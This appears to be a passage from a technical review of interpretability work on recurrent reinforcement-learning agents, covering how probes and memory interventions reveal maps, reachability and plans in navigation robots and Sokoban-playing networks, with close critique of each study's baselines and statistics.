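An early tool left the interpretation to people. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019), in *DRLViz*, drew an agent's memory as a heat map with time running from left to right. The agent plays Ordered k-item with four items, and its GRU memory consists of 128 numbers between −1 and 1. Each number gets a row, and each of up to 525 time-steps gets a column. The rows start in an arbitrary order, so the analyst can sort them, for example by how much each number changes during a chosen part of the episode:

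$$\text{change}_i = \sum_t |h_{t,i} - h_{t+1,i}|$$

Below the heat map, the tool displays facts from the simulator, such as when a health pack is in view, so the analyst can look for rows that change at the same moments.

Three reinforcement-learning researchers tried the tool for 35 minutes each. One noticed two rows that became active around the time the agent collected the third item, the health pack, and stayed active while it looked for the fourth. He interpreted them as flags that record the collection, but they became active four steps before it, so they may have encoded something else, such as the health pack being close.

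Another researcher found a row that switched from blue to orange when a green armour came into view, and first concluded that it meant "has seen the green armour". Other episodes didn't fit this description, so he settled on a more complicated one, in which the row depended on seeing either of two armours and on having collected the green one.

The last item in this task is again a blue sphere. In one episode the agent passed the sphere too early to collect it, and the heat map did not visibly change. The researchers concluded that the agent stores which items it has collected, but not the position of every item it has seen. This strategy would differ from the one EgoMap's pictures suggest. But a position spread thinly over 128 rows would be hard to see, and a probe trained to predict the sphere's position would be a better test. Jaunet and colleagues present such findings as hypotheses to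 check by other means.

They also removed part of an agent's memory in an easier task, where the agent has to collect health packs to survive. They set the less active half of its 512-number memory to zero. Over 100 episodes, the agent survived for 494 steps on average instead of 504. So the agent may not need a given row of its memory, even if that row shows a striking pattern.

### Reachable places

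*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) introduces iSEE, a system that uses trained probes instead of visual inspection to examine agents in simulated rooms. PointGoal agents must reach given coordinates, and ObjectGoal agents must find a given kind of object, such as a bowl. Both have a GRU memory of 512 units.

Some probes predicted whether the agent could reach a particular spot, which is a simple affordance. The researchers placed points every 30 degrees around the agent, at distances of two, four and six grid steps, and took the correct answers from the simulator. Each probe was a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers trained the probes on 28,000 moments and tested them on 20,000 from other rooms.

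In these tests a person, not the agents, steered through the rooms, bumping into things on purpose and revisiting places. Every network received the same observations, so none could score better just by taking a more informative route.

The better of two ObjectGoal agents found its target in 45.8 per cent of episodes. For the spot two grid steps straight ahead, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the truth and an AUC of 0.75. An AUC of 0.75 means that the probe gives a randomly chosen reachable case a higher score than a randomly chosen unreachable one 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

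Probes on three comparison networks did much worse. One was an agent that had a simpler vision network and found its target in only 12.4 per cent of episodes. The other two had untrained GRUs, and one of them used the same pretrained vision network as the better agent. Training the GRU therefore made reachability easier to decode, which is good evidence that the agent learned something about where it can go.

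It is much weaker evidence that the agent *remembers* where it can go. The probe did best straight ahead and worst behind the agent, which would make sense if the memory mostly described the current view. An agent that remembered the corridor it had just walked up would also store the free space behind it.

The PointGoal agents show why the comparison with untrained networks matters. The better agent reached its goal in 92.5 per cent of episodes, and probes could predict reachability in every direction, but they could do the same with untrained networks.

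Dwivedi and colleagues traced this to the inputs. PointGoal agents always receive their distance and direction to the goal. When the researchers blanked out the images and left only these readings, places behind the agent became the easiest to predict. They reasoned that if the distance to the goal has just changed, the agent must have moved, so the place it came from must be free. When they replaced the readings with noise instead, places ahead were again the easiest to predict, but training still made no difference for the agent with the pretrained vision network.

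### Masking units

To choose which units to mask, Dwivedi and colleagues calculated how much each one contributed to a probe's prediction. They used Shapley values, which come from game theory. Put the $M$ units in some order $R$, reveal them to the probe one at a time, and record how much the prediction changes when unit $i$ appears. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_R \left[ f(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - f(P_i^R) \right]$$

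Here $P_i^R$ is the set of units that come before $i$, and $f$ is the probe's expected output given only the units in brackets. If two units carry the same information and either one alone raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, each gets a value of 0.2. A Shapley value measures a unit's importance to the probe, which may differ from its importance to the agent.

The researchers then masked the selected units, fixing them at their average values, while the agent navigated. In the ObjectGoal agent, masking 10 of the units that predicted whether the target was visible lowered path efficiency far more than masking 50 random units. Masking reachability units had a smaller effect on efficiency but raised the success rate. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the agent may have explored more. In a PointGoal agent, masking 50 reachability units had almost no effect.

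Reachability was decodable in both kinds of agent, but the evidence that the agents used it is weak. The unmasked units may have carried the same information. The researchers may also have missed the effect because they recorded success, path efficiency and episode length, but not collisions, which should become more frequent when an agent can no longer tell whether the way ahead is free.

Even a large drop in performance after masking units can mislead about what information an agent uses. When the researchers masked the 50 units that best predicted a PointGoal agent's distance from its *starting point*, success fell almost to zero. However, six of those units also helped to predict the distance to the *goal*, and masking only these six caused a drastic drop too. The first result therefore doesn't establish that the agent relies on knowing how far it has come.

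### The robot in 262 episodes

Janny and colleagues studied a wheeled robot that had learned to navigate entirely in simulation. They examined what the robot's memory contained and how that memory affected its driving over 262 episodes in a real building.

The robot has a colour camera, four depth sensors that together provide a scan of distances, and two estimates of its position, one from its wheels and the other from a laser scanner. Three times a second, it picks one of 28 combinations of forward speed and turning speed. Its memory is a two-layer GRU, and a single linear layer converts the memory into an action. The robot trained for 500 million steps in scanned buildings, with a simulation of how it speeds up, brakes and turns.

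An agent trained with the simulated physics steered the robot to its goal in 92.5 per cent of real episodes, averaged over four rounds of 20, compared with 10 per cent for an agent trained with instant changes of speed.

The researchers trained one probe on simulated buildings to map free and blocked space in a 3-by-3-metre square around the robot, then tested it on memories from the real robot. When they laid the predicted maps from 14 episodes over the building's floor plan, the maps matched it closely, even around doors and glass walls. This looks much better than the earlier attempt to decode floor plans from agents with depth cameras, but the task is easier because the map covers only the space within a metre or two of the robot, much of which is in view.

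The probe's errors also suggest that it relied heavily on current sensor readings. It did badly in the zone around the robot that the depth sensors can't see, where a spatial memory should help most because the robot may have seen those places a moment earlier. A separate analysis of the inputs found that the robot's success depended mainly on the distance scan and the wheel-based position estimate, and much less on the camera.

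The combined map's large-scale layout also comes from the robot's estimated position, not from the memory. Janny and colleagues placed each small map at that position, so the rooms would line up even if the memory contained nothing about how they connect. Overlapping many predictions also smooths out the errors in any one of them. The researchers report no comparison with an untrained network or with a probe that receives only the current sensor readings, and either would help to show what the memory adds.

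**Predicting its own motion.** A robot that chooses an action three times a second has to allow for how far it will roll before its next choice. Janny and colleagues suspected that the robot had learned a process like a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts position from a model of motion, then corrects the prediction using sensor readings.

In simulation, they altered either the robot's physics or its wheel-based position readings. To compare these changes, they measured how far, in metres, each one moved the robot from its expected path over 1,000 five-second sequences of commands. For a given distance, errors in the position readings lowered the success rate most, but a slower response or different damping lowered it almost as much. This fits the idea of prediction and correction, but it would also fit a robot that makes no predictions and has only learned reactions suited to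 its normal physics.

The probes tested prediction more directly. From the memory at one moment, they had to predict the robot's position and heading at each of the next 20 steps, or about six seconds ahead. The simplest used a separate linear layer for each step:

$$\hat{p}_{t+i} = W_i h_t + b_i$$

On 39,000 trajectories in unfamiliar simulated buildings, the average position error was 0.77 metres. The robot could travel about six metres in that time at its top speed of one metre per second, so the error is fairly small. A second method ran the agent's own GRU forward, with an extra trained network standing in for new observations, and had an error of 0.56 metres.

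A third probe reached a lower error, 0.44 metres, but for each future step it also received the goal and the action the robot took just before that step. Beyond the first step, the robot hadn't yet chosen this action at the time of the memory, and its choice may have depended on what it saw in between. The lower error therefore can't count as evidence of what the memory contained.

**Short plans.** The robot's future position depends on its future actions, so Janny and colleagues also take the predictions as evidence of a short plan. In some examples, the predicted path turned where the robot later turned.

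A probe may be able to predict the robot's movements even if the memory contains no plan. The memory receives the robot's current speed, the direction of the goal and the distances to nearby walls. A probe trained on thousands of trajectories could use these to guess that a robot heading for a wall, with the goal to its left, will turn left. A useful baseline would be a probe given only the current inputs. If a probe given the memory predicted better, particularly where the robot could reasonably go either way, that would be stronger evidence of a plan.

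### Reading the value estimate after the fact

Training also produced a critic, a network that uses the memory to estimate how much more reward the robot will collect. Janny and colleagues plotted this estimate for one episode, a demonstration in a crowded building.

People were blocking the door on the robot's chosen route. The robot turned south to look for another way, and the estimate fell. It then tried and failed to get past some glass panels to the north, and the estimate went below zero. When it gave up and turned back, the estimate rose sharply, although the robot was still far from the goal. It went through another door and reached the goal, where the estimate settled at 2.5, the reward for success.

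The researchers see the jump as a sign that the robot was replanning and knew where it stood among the possible routes. The estimate does seem to reflect more than the next action. But the critic predicts reward and doesn't choose the robot's actions. During training, the robot earned reward for getting closer to the goal along a walkable route. Turning away from a dead end could raise the estimate simply because robots facing open space usually do well. With many such episodes, one could check whether the estimate rises before the robot starts to turn or only once its view has changed.

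Other results suggest that the robot does not plan over long distances. Janny and colleagues compared its actions in 60 episodes with those of a conventional planner that had the floor plan. The robot and the planner tended to agree near doors. On one route, where the walkable path was much longer than the straight line to the goal, the robot failed every time. They also describe "tunnel vision", in which the robot drove into an area that a person could have seen was closed off. They report no evidence of correct long-term plans.

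### Clearing the robot's memory

To test whether the robot used its memory, Janny and colleagues set the entire memory to zero at regular intervals. Each time, they also moved the origin of the robot's coordinates to its current position and updated the goal's coordinates to match, so the robot still had the information it needed to find the goal.

| When the memory was cleared | Success | Path efficiency |
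|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 32.3% |
| Only within 2 metres of the goal (the normal setting) | 100% | 63.3% |
| Also every 30 seconds | 85% | 58.9% |
| Also every 10 seconds | 80% | 59.9% |
| Also every 3 seconds | 75% | 55.9% |

Clearing the robot's memory more often led to more failures, and the researchers report that the robot got stuck because it no longer remembered where it had been. The size of the effect is uncertain. They list these tests under a set of 14 episodes, but success rates of 85, 80 and 75 per cent are impossible with 14 episodes. They fit 20 episodes, in which case each row of the table would differ from the next by a single episode. The normal robot averaged 92.5 per cent on the full set of 20, so the true drop may be smaller than it appears in the table.

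The robot still reached most of its goals when its memory was cleared every three seconds, which left it with only about nine decisions' worth of experience. This fits the conjecture that sighted agents have little need to build a map. The memory probably matters mainly on the few routes where the robot has to back out of a dead end.

The first row is stranger, because keeping the memory near the goal was harmful. The robot tended to stop too early. Janny and colleagues link this to the goal coordinates, which stay fixed to the starting point while the robot moves. Clearing the memory also reset the coordinates, so we can't tell from the table which of the two changes solved the problem.

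### Position in a foraging agent

The agent in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* has more reason to remember places. It lives in a simulated world of 96 by 96 cells, sees only the 9 by 11 patch around it, and has to find food and water while avoiding predators. Linear probes on its GRU memory could predict its position relative to its starting point up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. Predictions of egocentric position were no better than chance.

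The probes worked only on agents trained with an extra signal. At every step, these agents also had to output their position relative to the start, and training penalised their errors. When the researchers trained agents on reward alone, the probes performed at chance. The extra signal also specified a frame fixed to the world, which may be why the probes found allocentric positions and not egocentric ones.

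The signal seemed useful in large arenas, where agents trained without it did worse, but not in small ones. However, this comparison was between separately trained agents, and the researchers did not alter the position stored in a trained agent's memory.

The predictions of *future* position need not come from a plan either. The baseline was the agent's average displacement, roughly the error from guessing that it stays put. A probe can beat that guess using only the current position, because the agent starts in the centre of the arena and often returns there. If it is near an edge now, it will probably be closer to the centre 50 steps later. A probe that receives only the current position would be a fairer baseline.

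The agents' choices are more convincing evidence that they use a memory of places. Across 7,978 decisions about which food patch to revisit, agents preferred patches where they had seen more animals to eat and met fewer predators. They also preferred patches they had visited recently, but this is harder to interpret because the analysis didn't include distance, and recently visited patches are often nearby.

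### Routes in a maze agent

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* reports experiments that did alter the agent's memory. The agent sees a 3-by-3 patch of a 10-by-10 maze and keeps its 128-number memory across repeated trips to the goal.

They converted each path into a small picture, then used canonical correlation analysis to find combinations of memory values that rose and fell together with combinations of pixels. Each of the first ten pairs had a correlation above 0.8. For comparison, they built a partly random memory that still produced the right actions, and it matched the pictures well only in the first few pairs. The actions alone therefore account for some of the match, but the trained memory also contains other information about the path.

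Normally, the agent took about 250 steps to settle on a good route. It took about 50 when the researchers inserted the memory from a good route at the start, even if they kept only the dimensions that best matched the path and randomised the rest. When they randomised those dimensions instead, it took about 250 again.

According to the introduction, path length doubled and success halved. The step counts show milder damage, since the agent only loses its head start and has to learn the route as usual. This is still good evidence that the agent uses a stored route, because the outcome depended on which dimensions the researchers preserved, but it doesn't show that the agent has a map of the maze. Blocking one cell of the route would help to distinguish the two, since an agent with a map should quickly find the next-best route.

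### The next action as a hidden source of probe accuracy

An agent's next action should be one of the easiest things to decode from memories like these, because the policy computes it from the same numbers. In the robot and the iSEE agents, a single linear layer does this, so a linear probe could match the policy by copying that layer's weights.

Anything that correlates with the next action then becomes partly decodable too. An agent about to turn usually has something in front of it, so a probe could detect obstacles better than chance by picking up on the intended turn. Researchers could check for this by training a second probe on only the policy's action probabilities. The partly random memory in the maze study served a similar purpose.

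Probing is now also a routine diagnostic tool. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* concerns simulated drones that a pilot or safety system sometimes takes over temporarily. After these interruptions, facts about the task were harder to decode from the drone's memory, and collisions became more likely. Three redesigned memories kept more of this information decodable, and the best reduced collisions after interruptions by 74 per cent. The lost information may have caused the collisions, but an interruption also leaves the drone in a place it wouldn't have chosen, which could affect its memory and its safety.

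### Baselines and interventions compared

| Study | What the researchers recovered | Baseline | Change to a trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaunet and colleagues | Items seen or collected, judged by eye | None | Zeroed half the memory, in another task |
| Dwivedi and colleagues | Reachable places, target visibility, distances | Untrained networks | Masked selected units and random units |
| Janny and colleagues | Nearby free space, future positions | None reported for an untrained network | Cleared the whole memory |
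| *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* | Past and future positions | Average displacement; agents without the extra training signal | None to the memory |
| *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* | Shape of the path | Random and partly random networks | Inserted or randomised selected dimensions |

The robot study has the most realistic setting, but its intervention doesn't closely match its probes. Clearing the memory removes everything at once, so we can't tell from the extra failures whether the robot had been using the nearby walls, a short plan or a record of where it had been. The intervention and probes match most closely in the maze study, because the researchers altered the same dimensions that they had linked to the path.

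A more specific test on the robot would be to change one remembered fact and check for a predicted change in behavior. For example, researchers could alter its memory so that the map probe shows a wall across an open doorway just outside the sensors' view, then see whether the robot turns away. Researchers have made this kind of change in agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

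## Sokoban agents: reading plans from memory and changing them

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The version researchers usually study has a playable board of 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. The agent pushes a box by walking into it but can't pull one, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A single wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the agent runs out of moves.

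The agent sees the whole board at every time-step, so it doesn't need to remember where the walls and boxes are. It can still use its memory to store decisions about what to do next. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such decisions in an agent's memory, then changed them to see whether the agent would act differently.

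### A memory in the shape of the board

The agent is a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is a grid and whose updates use small filters. This agent has three layers, each with 32 channels for every square of the board, so each layer holds 2,048 numbers. At each time-step, the network runs through all three layers three times before it picks an action. Each run is called a tick.

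This memory is a map, but unlike EgoMap's, it has no programmed rule for what to write where. The 3-by-3 filters combine each cell with its immediate neighbours, which makes a square's own cell a natural place to store information about it. The network also feeds back a summary of each layer's whole grid, so some information can cross the board quickly.

The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model of the game for trying out moves in advance. It learned from rewards of 1 for each box pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and penalties of 1 for each box pushed off a target and 0.01 for every step. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels from Boxoban, a standard collection.

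The agent also solved more of the harder levels when the researchers made it stand still for the first few steps. The board doesn't change during that time, so the benefit must come from extra computation. This is consistent with planning, but it doesn't show what the network computes.

### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, and they defined two labels to look for at each square. One is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square. The other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers can fill them in only after the episode.

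Suppose a box stands three squares to the left of a target, and the agent later pushes it straight there. The box's square and the next two get the push label "right", and the target gets "never". Once the box has left its first square, that square's label changes to "never", unless the agent will later push another box off it.

The researchers trained linear probes to predict these labels from the 32 numbers in a square's cell. Such a probe has only 160 weights. They used 3,000 episodes for training and 1,000 for testing, all on Boxoban levels. Since most squares are labelled "never", a probe that always gave that answer would have high accuracy and no value. The researchers therefore calculated an F1 score for each label:

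$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For the label "left", for example, $P$ is the share of the probe's "left" predictions that are correct, and $R$ is the share of true "left" squares that the probe labels correctly. The average weights the five labels equally, so a probe that always answered "never" would score below 0.2.

The table gives these averages for probes that receive one cell and probes that receive a 3-by-3 patch. The first row is a baseline in which the probe receives the raw board instead of the agent's memory.

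| Probe input | Agent's steps, one cell | Agent's steps, 3 by 3 | Box pushes, one cell | Box pushes, 3 by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Giving a linear probe the neighbouring squares as well doubles its score on the raw board but adds little to its score on the agent's memory. A single memory cell therefore holds most of the information the probe can use.

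The one-cell baseline is easy to beat because it receives only the current contents of one square, such as a box or a wall. A memory cell can contain information from all over the board, even before the network has learned to plan. An untrained DRC would be a harder baseline to beat. The closest reported comparison is a series of probes on the agent during its first 50 million training steps. The probes' scores rose during that period, so the network's design alone can't account for them.

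The agent's next action can make probes of a flat memory look better than they are. This is less of a problem here, because the next action could explain a correct prediction for the square beside the agent but not for a box on the far side of the board.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves. They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action from one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights but did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The researchers concluded that the agent doesn't plan this way, although the list could be present in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

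### Plans drawn as arrows

When the researchers drew the decoded labels as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths often contained mistakes, mostly in how the agent would walk between pushes, and later steps nearly always corrected them. The researchers suggest that the agent works out routes for the boxes first and then fills in its own movements.

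In one level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor to the nearest target. Pushing it there would have cut the agent off from another box, and over the next few ticks the arrows switched to a longer route. In other levels, the arrows led two boxes to the same target before one path moved to a different target. Several paths often grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard planning method that searches from both the start and the goal.

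The researchers designed these levels to make such changes easy to see, so the examples don't show how often the changes happen. For a broader measure, they made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. This gave the network 15 extra ticks in each episode, and over those ticks the decoded plans came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely.

A higher probe score doesn't necessarily mean a better plan, because the probes are scored against what the agent did. An agent that settled on a bad route and stuck to it would also score well. *Looped Actor* (2026) presents a newer network that outperforms DRC agents on Boxoban. It instead measures how well probes can decode the optimal plan.

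Bush and colleagues have other evidence that the extra ticks improve the agent's choices. They built levels in which a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target earns an immediate reward but blocks the way to another box at the far end. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridors were two squares long, but it needed three when they were 14 squares long. One would expect this if a path has to spread back from the far end before it can affect the first push.

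In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) saw plans build up over time in other Sokoban networks. They applied the same kind of probe to a two-layer and a four-layer network. The four-layer network's decoded plan was more complete at first, but the two-layer network's caught up within a few steps, and the two networks performed almost equally well. The two-layer network's memory seems to have let it spread its planning over several steps.

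Bush and colleagues also removed the agent from the board. Arrows still formed between boxes and targets, although in some levels they later vanished. The probes had learned to predict the agent's behaviour, but with no agent there was none to predict, so the network seems to compute routes for boxes even when nothing can push them. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows went round it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows changed in some levels and stayed on the old route in others.

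### Sending the agent the long way round

Next, Bush and colleagues changed the plans. A linear probe has a vector of 32 weights for each label. If $g$ is the content of a cell and $w_k$ is the vector for label $k$, the intervention is

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

For example, this pushes the cell towards what the probe reads as "right". The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or long path, and another 200 in which it can push a box along a short or long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short one. Each set consists of 25 designs, rotated and reflected.

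To change this, they added the "never" vector to the cells along the short way at every step. They also added a direction vector to the first cell of the long way until the agent or the box started along it. The intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long way. For comparison, they repeated everything with random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates as percentages, with standard deviations over five probes.

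| Layer changed | Agent's path, trained | Agent's path, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors worked better in every case, but the results for the random ones varied widely. Five percentages can't average 27.8 with a standard deviation of 37.9 unless at least one is close to 70 or higher, so at least one random vector sent the agent the long way in most levels. This probably happened because there are only two ways to go, and anything that disrupts the short one favours the other. The box result in layer 3 is the most convincing because random vectors almost never produced it.

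The "never" vector is also ambiguous, because the label "never" applies to all wall squares as well as to open squares that the agent doesn't plan to use. Adding this vector to a path might change the agent's intention, or it might have much the same effect as building a wall there. Probes trained only on open squares would help to distinguish these possibilities.

When the researchers added only the direction vectors and left out the "never" vectors, success fell in both kinds of level, but much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. The high scores for the agent's path may therefore come more from steering the agent away from the short path than from giving it a new plan. For boxes, the direction vector seems to matter more.

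Another experiment made the agent play better. In 200 levels with a corridor that the agent could block, it solved none by default but most when given extra time to stand still. Bush and colleagues got it to solve such levels without the extra time by adding a single arrow pointing into the corridor, as if the plan had already spread back from the far end. This worked well in layer 2. An arrow for pushing the first box out of the way worked in layer 3, but in layer 2 it did no better than a random vector. The effect depends on both the arrow's meaning and the layer it is added to, which is hard to explain as general disruption.

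In these experiments, the researchers decoded an intended move from the agent's memory, replaced it with another, and predicted what the agent would do. EgoMap's heat maps and the robot's decoded surroundings are pictures of memory that were never tested this way.

### Single changes in difficult levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a similar study on another DRC agent at about the same time, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They criticised the handcrafted levels of Bush and colleagues as toy problems. The criticism applies to the interventions but not to the probes, which Bush and colleagues had tested on standard levels. The two studies share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, so they aren't fully independent.

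On hard Boxoban levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the agent's memory just enough for the probe to predict a chosen direction, and set the probe's scores for the other labels to zero. They succeeded in redirecting a box in 49.3 per cent of attempts. The agent often did not make pushes that would have trapped the box, so they also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping it. By this more generous measure, the success rate was 82.5 per cent.

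Changing the agent's own direction worked only 7.1 per cent of the time, or 20.7 per cent by the generous measure. The rate in the handcrafted levels was 90 to 99 per cent, but the tests differed in method as well as difficulty. Bush and colleagues changed a whole route at every step and left one good alternative, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the agent stood, so the agent's memory still held the old plan everywhere else.

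When the interventions stopped, the agent usually replaced the inserted plan with a better one and followed that, because the network keeps revising its memory using the current board.

The probes also helped to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. The walking seems to give the network time to plan. At the start of such circles, the decoded box plans had an F1 score of 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at matched moments in other episodes, and they then improved faster than usual. When the researchers made the agent stand still for as many steps as the circle would have taken, it then followed the same route as it had after circling for at least 30 steps in 60 per cent or more of the levels.

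### Plans in individual channels

A probe combines many channels, and some of them may just happen to correlate with the plan. In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of the network's hidden state, the output that each LSTM layer passes on. Many channels have a simple meaning, such as "a box on this square will move right".

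Of the 59 path channels, they labelled 20 for box movements, 10 for the agent's movements and 29 as combining several directions. Another eight channels mainly mark targets, eight represent the agent's next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

Many channels store their arrows a square or two away from the square they describe, always with the same offset. The researchers corrected for this before drawing the arrows. Without the correction, a viewer might see a path running through a wall and mistake it for an error in the agent's plan.

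To find out which channels need to hold information over time, the researchers wiped what selected channels had carried over and recomputed them from the latest observation. Doing this to the path channels lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 per cent, while doing it to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. There are more path channels, but wiping a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3 per cent. The agent therefore depends heavily on remembering its plan, even though it can see the whole board.

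The researchers then edited the channels to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with their earlier probes.

| What the researchers changed | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that cover the whole board | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9 ± 0.4 |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1 ± 1.9 |
| Box path channels | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
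| Memory, using the box probe | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Agent path channels | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Memory, using the agent probe | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

The top two rows are weak evidence about planning, because those channels sit just before the output and represent an action the network has already chosen. The path channels are more informative. They clearly beat the probe for the agent's own path, but for boxes they lead by only 3.8 points, with a margin of error of more than two points on each figure. The box probe had evidently found much of what the agent uses, so Taufeeque and colleagues' conclusion that probes find a "predictive, not causal" representation is too strong for boxes.

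Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions, and the network can hold both plans at once. Short-term channels represent moves up to about 10 steps away, and long-term channels represent moves about 10 to 50 steps away. After the first box has crossed, the second box's move passes from a long-term channel to a short-term one. Bush and colleagues labelled only the *next* push from each square, so an arrow picture based on their labels would show only the first crossing.

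### How the weights extend a path

Taufeeque and colleagues could also trace much of the planning process in the network's weights. Let $R(x,y)$ be the activation for "push right" at column $x$ and row $y$, and $D(x,y)$ the activation for "push down", with rows numbered from the top. If we leave out the LSTM's gates and merge channels with similar roles, one update of "push right" looks roughly like this:

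$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) + a\,R(x-1,y) + b\,R(x+1,y) + c\,D(x,y-1) - d\,D(x,y) + E(x,y)$$

The terms have the following roles:

- The $a$ term extends a path forwards. A box pushed right from the previous square will arrive here, so it can continue to the right.
- The $b$ term extends a path backwards. If the plan includes a push right from the next square, a push right from here would bring the box there.
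- The $c$ term adds a turn. A box pushed down from the square above will arrive here and can then go right.
- The $d$ term makes competing directions weaken each other at the same square.
- The $E$ term comes from the board and fixed features in memory. It starts paths near boxes and targets, and it is negative at obstacles.

The researchers call the filters behind the first three terms plan-extension kernels. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

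Suppose a box is on square 1 of an open row and the target is on square 6. The finished plan has "push right" on squares 1 to 5. The plan starts with only square 1, where the box stands, and square 5, next to the target. The first update adds squares 2 and 4, and the second adds square 3, where the two ends meet. Working forwards from the box alone would take four updates.

If a path runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the path and weakens it, so another path can replace it. To test this, the researchers made such negative values positive. This kept the neighbouring part of the path from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels, but in only 48.9 per cent in short-term channels, possibly because negative values in short-term channels also help the network choose between paths. In one example, the altered plan ran through a wall. The test measured changes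 inside the network, not in the agent's behaviour.

In a test level with two equally good routes, one route normally suppressed the other quickly. Removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels kept both routes active.

They also used their account to improve the agent. On boards much larger than those in training, long paths faded before their ends could meet. A simple zigzag level defeated the network once the board was larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let it solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25. A larger multiplier could make the plans chaotic. (For these boards, the researchers replaced the network's last layers, which fit only one size, with a probe for the next action.)

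This explanation also covers how the network builds the plan, while the probe-based one shows only what the plan is and that changing it affects what the agent does. The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four more separately trained networks. They still can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why a tiny change to an obstacle sometimes changes the agent's route.

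### Whether this counts as search

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them guide its behaviour. The interventions are good evidence that plans guide behaviour, but evaluation is harder to establish. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their agent did not search explicitly, because they could not find a value for each competing plan. In 2025, they described competing paths in which the more strongly activated one wins, and likened this strength to an estimate of how good each move is.

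To show what the strength measures, the researchers placed two unfinished paths in memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path. When the longer path was three squares short and the shorter one was two, it chose the shorter. The network usually picks short routes because they connect first, and it doesn't seem to compare the lengths of finished routes.

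This is a form of search, since the network develops alternative routes and drops those that hit obstacles. But it compares them more crudely than a planner that adds up the reward for each route. Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless present the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The evidence is good if connecting boxes to targets counts as a goal, but weaker if a mesa-optimizer has to represent how good each outcome would be.

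### Affordances and intentions

The arrows in the decoded plans show what the agent plans to do, not everything it could do (its affordances). A box may be free to move in three directions, but the plan has an arrow for only one. Likewise, "Never" covers both impossible and unnecessary pushes.

The path channels come closer to separating these cases, because obstacles produce negative values, while an unused square may have little activation. A probe could test this by predicting whether a push is *possible* on squares where the agent never makes that push. To show that the agent uses this information, one could then mark a possible push as impossible in memory and see whether the agent takes a detour.

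### Choosing what to look for

Both research groups began by looking for future moves on individual squares. A probe can detect only what its labels describe, so with poorly chosen labels, the same agent could have seemed to have no plan.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, provide a check on the findings of Bush and colleagues. They gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and asked whether agents of that kind plan, without telling them the findings. On average, the teams recovered 75.8 per cent of 11 findings. They usually arrived at similar labels, but did less well with interventions and did not discover that plans grow from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered only 6 to 19 per cent, partly because they chose unsuitable things to probe early on.

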